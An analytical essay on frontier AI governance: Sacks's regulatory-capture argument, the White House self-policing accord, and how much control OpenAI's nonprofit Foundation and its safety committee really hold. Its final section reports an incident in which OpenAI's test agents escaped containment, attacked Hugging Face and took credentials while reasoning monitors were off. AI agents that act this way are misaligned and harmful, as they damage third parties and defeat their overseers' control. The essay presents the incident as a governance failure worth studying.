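David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Since October 2025, he has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In August 2026, he compared proposals for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", where every model would wait in line like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei published a legislative plan that included mandatory risk assessments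 and independent audits. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" too, objecting that "big labs can absorb" such fixed costs (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

The arithmetic supports his argument if everyone has to comply. Suppose that audits and the staff to handle them cost $10 million a year. Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, while a startup with sales of $20 million would pay half of its revenue.

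Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has answered that simple rules can include thresholds that protect startups. This meets the objection for companies well below the threshold, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Lawmakers would have to weigh the safety gap left by exempting these models against the costs, described by Sacks, of regulating them.

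Townhall also argues against regulation by citing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. That board decided who could enter the business, which an audit does not do. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, and the comparison is fairer for that power. California's SB 53 is a milder law that requires transparency. If small developers keep appearing and raising money in the state, the prediction that such laws would crush them will have been wrong.

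Sacks would rely on product liability instead, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. This would burden harmless startups less, because the cost depends on what a product does. But a small company whose model enabled a vast cyberattack could not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Sacks's remedy also depends on courts, so he cannot consistently complain that lawsuits in general hold the industry back.

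### Developers who ask for limits

On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people and said developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". By contrast, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have played down the danger of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

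Each side's opinion suits its business, so pointing to self-interest doesn't settle which side is right. Rules would probably hurt Anthropic less than they would hurt smaller rivals, an approval process would hurt Meta's open models, and Nvidia sells more chips when everyone races.

In September, Sacks's answer to Amodei and Altman about slowing down was "go ahead." Their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, so they didn't need anyone's permission. Both companies have since slowed down a little. OpenAI held back a model that failed its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks.

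But the duopoly is less secure than Sacks thinks, because the lead changes quickly. Either company could lose its position within months if it slowed down and its rivals did not, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds all developers.

Sacks's strongest point is that an American law would not bind China. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If the wait stopped all progress, it would use up half to three-quarters of the four-month lead over the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. The real loss would be smaller because other research could continue, but repeated waits could add up.

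Sacks's own advice has the same drawback. A day after telling the two companies to go ahead with a slowdown, he warned that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). A voluntary slowdown loses as much time as a compulsory one of the same length, although a company can end it overnight, while Congress may take years to repeal a law. The argument from China would be much weaker if Chinese developers did not narrow the gap while American companies slowed down.

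### The White House accord

For now, the United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep an internal team to make sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor is to assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

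Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

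People who fear regulation can point to the accord as proof that developers will accept outside audits without a statute. Even Zuckerberg and Huang signed a text that says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

But the accord has no penalties, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The best evidence that self-policing works would be a company withholding a profitable model because of an auditor's adverse finding. If a company released a model despite such a finding, the accord would give nobody the power to stop it.

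## The case that competition has overridden the public purpose

Critics of the frontier developers agree that commercial pressure is overriding the companies' public purpose, but they disagree about what the public has lost and who should put it right. Some argue that OpenAI's assets belonged to the public, that investors obtained part of them, and that attorneys general must enforce what the company still owes. Others, many of them law professors, doubt that any legal structure can hold a company to its mission for long, so they want governments to write the rules. A third complaint is that the funding ties rivals to a few suppliers and spreads any losses to people who never chose the risk. Campaigners sometimes make two of these arguments in the same article, but some of the remedies would undo each other.

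### What OpenAI still owes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that pledged to keep its assets "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. None of its large rivals began as a charity, so critics have a legal argument against OpenAI that they don't have against Google or Anthropic.

Few people can take that argument to court. Usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over its directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, doesn't let donors sue. Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general, which is why so much of the campaign has consisted of letters to California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

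In April 2025, more than 50 organizations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, signed a petition to California Attorney General Bonta. The groups asked him to halt OpenAI's conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. California had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, which also started as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

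Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, valued OpenAI's nonprofit assets at more than $300 billion. That was roughly the valuation of the whole company, including the part investors had paid for, so the charity's fair share was presumably smaller. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion. Altman had promised that independent financial advisers would support the amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says its nonprofit will remain in control of its for-profit business* (2025). But Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the amount was fair, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), asked Bonta in May to commission an outside valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

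These critics have good evidence that funding drove OpenAI's restructuring, because investors wrote their demands into contracts. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt if the company had not converted, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate leading the next round, could cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 (Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025)). SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalization.

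A fair price would not satisfy critics who care most about control. Fortune contrasted the petition's focus on market value with a second open letter, from a group that included former OpenAI employees. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) also puts control first. Its latest update, from lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, describes the recapitalization as a major loss for the public, partly because it removed the cap on investors' returns.

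That cap let investors receive up to 100 times what they put in. On Microsoft's $13 billion, that would be $1.3 trillion, more than all of OpenAI is worth today. The multiple may have been lower on some of the money, but the cap would still have mattered mainly if OpenAI became enormously more valuable. Weiss (2026) adds that investors can often get around profit caps by benefiting indirectly. For instance, a cloud company can make money by selling computing to a developer it partly owns.

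On the coalition's reading, directors must still consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to explain publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", how the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and whether its rights will survive a stock-market listing. It also calls for the Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive who can help oversee the company.

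OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The coalition asks what OpenAI has done to prepare for that. The lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so it is hard to see how OpenAI would decide when to stop competing.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and accuses the company's leaders of self-dealing. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and another director personally held shares. EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the contract (Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs'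 ties*).

The report card gives too much weight to the removal of one word from OpenAI's mission statement. The 2023 version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the company's tax filing for 2024 omitted "safely". But the purpose clause in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, as quoted in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, didn't contain the word either. The rules worth enforcing are the separate safety rules in the agreement with California.

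Even complete success would bind only OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy themselves point out that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and have no charity controlling their boards. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure spoiled its share sale, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

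### How amoral drift works

The report card also says that "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. If that is true, better enforcement may not help much. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offered a reason in 2017. They argued that market pressure tends to make public companies shed their social commitments, even when shareholders aren't greedy, and called this "amoral drift."

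Suppose Quarry AI, the invented company used earlier, has a million small shareholders and no founder in control. A bidder offers more than the market price for its shares and plans to recover the money by dropping Quarry's safety tests. One shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, but she would give up $20,000 to save the tests. She should refuse only if her shares have more than a 5% chance of deciding the outcome. In general, she sells if her gain exceeds *p* × *h*, where *h* is the value she puts on preventing the harm and *p* is the chance that her decision prevents it. With a million shareholders, *p* is almost zero, so she sells. Others reason the same way, and the tests disappear even if most owners wanted to keep them.

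Quarry's directors expect this, so they drop the tests themselves to keep control, which raises the share price and leaves the bidder with nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales expect the same result without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. Directors of a public benefit corporation can't claim that duty.

Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company from hostile bidders by taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving a founder extra votes or using a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted similar arrangements. Yet OpenAI's nonprofit board lost its most important fight, in November 2023, even though no hostile bidder was involved.

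Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies a few weeks later. He argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda (2023). The *Harvard Law Review* chapter extends the argument to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits.

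A young AI company needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing, but it can't pay for all of this in cash, so it pays partly in shares. A salaried employee or a supplier awaiting payment would normally prefer a cautious company, since they would lose a job or a payment if it failed and gain little extra if it succeeded. Shares give them a reason to favor riskier and more profitable choices. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also stop the company from operating by withdrawing their work or their servers, and taking votes away from investors doesn't change that.

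The events of 2023 fit this case well. OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares, and outside buyers started to back away. The sale finally closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft assured them all of jobs. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

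The chapter calls its account of motives speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman, or resented a board that explained itself badly. Whatever their motives, the board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive but was too weak to make the dismissal last.

Cash has become less scarce since then, at least at Anthropic, which could now pay many employees without issuing shares, although researchers still expect shares. A hostile bid, the older danger, is unlikely despite Anthropic's listing, because its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

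Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion by comparing companies. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest, because they need to raise so much capital. Each has a different legal form, which suggests that legal form has little effect on how they behave.

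"Any tension" is too strong. OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested delays to two releases, and Anthropic has postponed a training run, although neither company is known to have given up much money as a result. Three companies competing with each other are also a small sample. Lévesque's comparison makes it hard to believe that a better charter would be enough, but it can't show that every charter is useless.

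Some evidence from outside AI suggests that structure can help. Foundations control many companies in Europe, and research cited in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter finds these companies fairly successful. It also suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission, which supports the campaigners who want separate boards at OpenAI. But the comparison is limited because a mature European company rarely has to pay both its staff and its main supplier in stock.

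### What the law professors would do

Tallarita would treat catastrophic AI risk more like nuclear proliferation or dangerous pathogens, where governments use extraordinary controls and don't depend on companies' boards. He accepts that good corporate governance can help in the meantime. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a conversation with Frazier (2026) about Anthropic's prospectus, he was still discussing how to make a safety commitment durable.

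The *Harvard Law Review* chapter also considers ways of changing what employees and investors gain from taking risks. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a danger that appeared ten years later would not affect the award. A company could also sell low-interest debt that turned into shares if it abandoned its mission, diluting everyone who had pushed for the change, but few investors would want to buy such debt. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not leave them to private arrangements.

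As a middle option, Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. OpenAI already has one at its Foundation. A legal requirement would extend the practice to its rivals, but according to the chapter's theory, the committees would still have to overcome opposition from staff and suppliers.

Public rules can weaken too, because companies that can sway their own boards can also lobby lawmakers. Strine (2025) stresses the "enduring importance of external regulation" of corporate AI and warns of the danger of letting corporations undermine it.

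### Who carries the losses

The complaint about funding has some official backing. In May 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings. They warned that state pensions would probably become "forced buyers" of its stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). A fund that tracks a stock index has to buy the companies in it, whatever its managers think of them. A teacher or police officer whose pension is in such a fund would then own part of OpenAI without having chosen to.

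The ten worried mainly about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to go further and pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's offering until the company discloses all the risks of its governance. They fear that a failed offering could shake an economy that increasingly depends on the AI boom.

Disclosure does little to protect funds that have to buy the stock, because they can't act on a warning. The attorneys general would do more for pension savers by asking the index companies to delay adding OpenAI, or by changing what their own states' pension funds have to hold.

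Competition authorities have also examined the stakes that suppliers hold in AI developers. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 over antitrust concerns. That October, Britain's competition authority announced an investigation of Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic, which it cleared the following month. Merger law is better suited to takeovers than to minority stakes tied to long supply relationships.

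Those stakes also give suppliers a reason to keep the competition going. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value in 2024 as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. Shareholders might also sell their stock in a cloud company that urged its AI partner to slow down.

The AI Now Institute made the broadest version of this case in 2025, when it called on opponents of corporate consolidation to contend with the AI industry. It rejects the idea that the industry's current path is inevitable. Its roadmap for campaigners includes "public-centered innovation without AI at the center", a much broader goal than improving how OpenAI runs its safety committee.

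Governments also have a stake in the boom. Investors put $366 billion of AI-related venture capital into California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The state therefore benefits when OpenAI raises money, which is awkward because it also enforces the company's charitable duties, although Bonta has still sued the company.

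### Remedies that undo each other

People who want OpenAI's duties enforced rely on a kind of governance structure that believers in amoral drift expect to fail. The two groups can still cooperate, since an attorney general can enforce an agreement while a legislature debates a law. But a safety committee that looks respectable could persuade lawmakers that no law is needed.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, have almost the opposite worry. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a deep and perhaps unmanageable conflict built in, because they take billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity. If Lévesque is right, those individuals will rarely use their power, and investors have less to fear than Fried and Reiter suppose.

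EyesOnOpenAI's demand for a proper valuation could also work against its demand for independence. The Foundation's stake is already worth close to $200 billion. As that stake grows, the Foundation would lose more by halting a valuable model and would more closely resemble the superstakeholders that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns about. Independent charities could avoid this problem by selling their shares, but transferring the money to them would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

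The same reform also can't always protect both the public and the shareholders. Aguilar and Bracy present the Foundation's control as a risk to investors, yet their coalition wants that control to be more independent. If a court gave the Foundation extra shares after a listing, the other shareholders, including the pension savers whom the ten attorneys general want to protect, would pay for them. OpenAI could tell investors frankly that the Foundation may put safety before their returns. That would be fair to people who choose to buy shares, but it wouldn't help those who are forced to.

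The deepest disagreement is over whether more competition is desirable. Antitrust authorities usually want more, but if competition pushes developers to cut corners, freeing them from their suppliers could make the race worse by adding stronger contestants. Nuclear-style controls, by contrast, could leave a few licensed companies with very little competition. Anyone who wants both safer development and less concentrated power will need rules that bind every developer, including new ones.

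### Warnings from inside

Employees helped bring Altman back in 2023, but some have since become prominent critics of the race. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving, days before the company's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years.

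A departure's timing doesn't reveal its cause, and a few resignations can't show what most employees think, let alone the public. But the resignations do complicate the theory of superstakeholders, because people who own shares, or might receive them, don't always push for profit. Coxon's message set off a debate across the industry, and Dario Amodei responded with his call for a slowdown.

The evaluation group METR has found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with AI's help. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200, and might choose 90, which is still 50% faster than before.

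## Does the nonprofit control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation has strong legal powers over OpenAI's for-profit company. It chooses all of the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so in most disputes between the two, mostly the same people would be on both sides. This arrangement developed over ten years as OpenAI repeatedly needed new kinds of investors, each of whom wanted something from the nonprofit.

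### A charity with a very large subsidiary

In 2015 OpenAI's founders created a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors choose their own successors. Donations funded it until 2019, when Microsoft was ready to invest $1 billion. To take the money, the directors moved the business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary, as Fried and Reiter recount. The nonprofit was left with little except its board. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

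That board kept full control. It ran the subsidiary and owed investors no duty to earn a profit. OpenAI needed capital, so it let investors profit, but it capped their returns and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, had a few minutes' warning.

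Safety was probably part of the reason. Fried and Reiter cite reports that the directors thought Altman was selling products too hastily and telling them too little, but they say the directors may simply have disliked him. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, jurors watched recorded testimony from two former directors. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that former board members had raised concerns about safety processes as the company changed.

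After the board dismissed Altman, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. That was a defensible statement of the nonprofit's legal position, but it persuaded almost none of the employees. About 700 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for Altman's return. The board gave in on November 22. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

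No court or shareholder overruled the board, which fits the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's argument about the power of staff and suppliers.

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the episode, which they call "double trouble" because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and also set back their own mission. The mission suffered, in their view, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start competing companies. The danger to investors was real, but the damage to the mission is harder to judge, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had kept quiet about a chief executive they didn't trust.

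OpenAI has since made a repeat harder. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, firing the chief executive takes the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, or six of the eight. Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, described the change in his evidence.

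The Foundation can get around this by replacing the company's directors. If an ordinary majority of its 11 board members is enough, the two who sit only on its board and four of the others could do so, but they would have to agree to remove the colleagues who oppose firing him and appoint people willing to do it.

### The plan to give up control

By late 2024, investors were making their funding conditional on an end to capped returns, and SoftBank soon did the same. In December, OpenAI announced a plan to drop the cap and end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would keep a "significant" minority stake and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

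In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but still intended to remove the cap. It said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, was more direct, saying in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the company changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

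Management had its own reason to like the new version. In February 2025, after Musk bid for the nonprofit's assets, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. Such rights would stop Musk or any other investor from replacing the board, whether or not the directors cared about the mission.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. He may be right that OpenAI had to offer investors ordinary shares. But the known conditions concerned the profit cap and the company's legal form, and SoftBank completed its investment with the nonprofit still in control. Unless investors had private terms that they later waived, the December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control even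 though OpenAI could have raised the money without doing so.

### Who owns OpenAI

When the recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership split on that day, and the older figures come from Fried and Reiter and from Not For Private Gain.

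| | Nonprofit | Microsoft | Employees and other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2023 | about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | 49% | about 49% |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | 26%, plus a warrant | about 27% | 47% |
| After the March 2026 funding round (estimate) | about 22% | about 23% | about 55% |

The last row assumes that all $122 billion raised in March bought new shares and that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft took any. OpenAI's page still shows the October 2025 split. The campaigners' figure of nearly $200 billion for the Foundation's stake also dates from the March round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At this autumn's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth around $275 billion, though later share issues have probably reduced the percentage.

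It is hard to say whether the Foundation got a fair price. It gave up its claim to everything above the caps, which OpenAI has not published in full. In return it got a much larger ordinary stake and the warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth $500 billion at the time, so a rise that large would value it at more than $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed when it ought to be cautious.

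Jennings hired Moelis & Company, an investment bank, to analyze the deal, which partly answers the complaint that nobody independent checked the price. But her announcement contains no valuation, and Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

Selling new shares shrinks the Foundation's portion of the profits without reducing its control. Only the Foundation holds Class N stock, a separate class of OpenAI stock that carries the right to appoint the company's directors.

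### What California's agreement requires

Jennings and Bonta set nearly the same conditions for not opposing the deal. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27. The first clause keeps both headquarters in California, which Bonta listed among his gains in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The clauses about control begin with the second.

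**Appointment and removal (clause 2).** The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock. The clause also gives it "the power and authority" to remove them, but without the word "sole". This difference matters, and some summaries have overlooked it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, for instance, describes a sole power to appoint and remove.

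Under the company's charter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Fried and Reiter. On a board of nine, that is three directors. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation fills the empty seats.

Removing a director would also require broad support among the other shareholders. If every share has one vote, Microsoft held 36% of the votes outside the Foundation at the closing, enough to block a removal by itself. By the March estimate, it holds just under 30% and could no longer do so. Not For Private Gain reads the rule differently and treats the Foundation's own shares as an obstacle to removal. If those shares count, removal at the closing would have required about nine-tenths of the other holders' votes. Fried and Reiter's reading is more specific, but under either one,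 investors can remove individual directors and cannot take over the board.

**Vetoes (clause 7).** The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets, or weaken the Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most new kinds of stock that could vote on directors. This stops the company from diluting the Foundation's control the way new shares dilute an ordinary founder's votes.

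**Only the mission counts in safety decisions (clause 8).** On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns or anything else. These issues include every official decision of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, the directors balance the mission against profit, as they would in any public benefit corporation (PBC).

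The nonprofit's biggest loss in 2025 was in the range of decisions its mission governs. Under the old structure, the mission came first in everything. OpenAI had also reserved artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the technology Microsoft could use, but both of those protections are gone. Not For Private Gain calls the result a significant downgrade because the mission now governs fewer decisions. Fried and Reiter find the old and new structures very similar because investors still can't dismiss the people guarding the mission.

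Clauses 9 to 11 cover the SSC, a committee of the Foundation whose chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, attends board meetings as an observer and receives all the information the directors get. The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must also give the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 resolution, which contain the details.

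**Separate directors (clause 14).** Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.

Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. He cannot veto it under this clause, but the notice gives him time to prepare a lawsuit.

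**Enforcement (clause 24).** Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum lists no penalties, and neither side can end it alone. Its parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so the nonprofit made the promises about the company's conduct on the company's behalf. A deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies signed for the nonprofit.

### The first year

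The best evidence that the SSC has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. He said it had also delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic, accepts this as compliance.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which models these were, how long they were delayed or how much the delays disrupted the company. Management's agreement to a request also doesn't show whether the committee could have ordered the delay. If the two delays lasted a few days each, they would show only that OpenAI tolerates a committee that causes it little disruption.

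According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation met the deadline for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9. The clause refers to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI's own page said an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board, but none did. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, raising the number of people who serve on both from seven to nine. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's services, and OpenAI's own board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

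OpenAI argues that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a separate board of part-time outsiders would know only what the company chose to tell it, while a director who sits on both boards learns much more. But the benefit depends on the directors remembering which duties they owe to each organization. The memorandum's remedy is annual training from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

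The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September, before the first was due. The first anniversary passed in late October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published a report since. Even a timely report would be limited, because the company writes it rather than the Foundation that is supposed to oversee the company.

There is no public evidence that anyone works full time for the SSC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grants and general operations. It planned to give away at least $1 billion within a year and was looking for an executive director to run the grantmaking. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though it has the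 power to halt releases.

Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation employees, technology and research free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC has no analysts of its own, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors haven't asked for any.

### The Hugging Face incident

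In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They copied private code and obtained internal credentials. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police.

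OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the testing. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, a team noticed in May that agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that halting it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

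Each of those choices looks like a safety and security decision, the one area in which the nonprofit kept full authority. Nobody has established whether the SSC heard about any of the warnings before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. California has sued both the company and the Foundation over the attack, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). It is also unknown how many of those cases reached the committee.

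It seems more likely that the SSC didn't know, given how slowly OpenAI itself understood what was happening. That would mean a committee of part-time directors was overseeing processes it couldn't observe, a problem that full-time staff would help to solve. If the SSC did know, it failed to act on a serious warning.

The incident also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. Its power to halt a release was of no use because the models had not been released yet. The SSC may review how the company develops models, and its right of approval over safety matters might well extend to risky tests. But the published text treats stopping a release as the strongest measure available and doesn't mention stopping a test or a training run.

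OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In August it paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules, and promised to revise its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. These steps were substantial and probably cost money, but public accounts present them as the company's decisions, so they are weak evidence that the nonprofit is in control.

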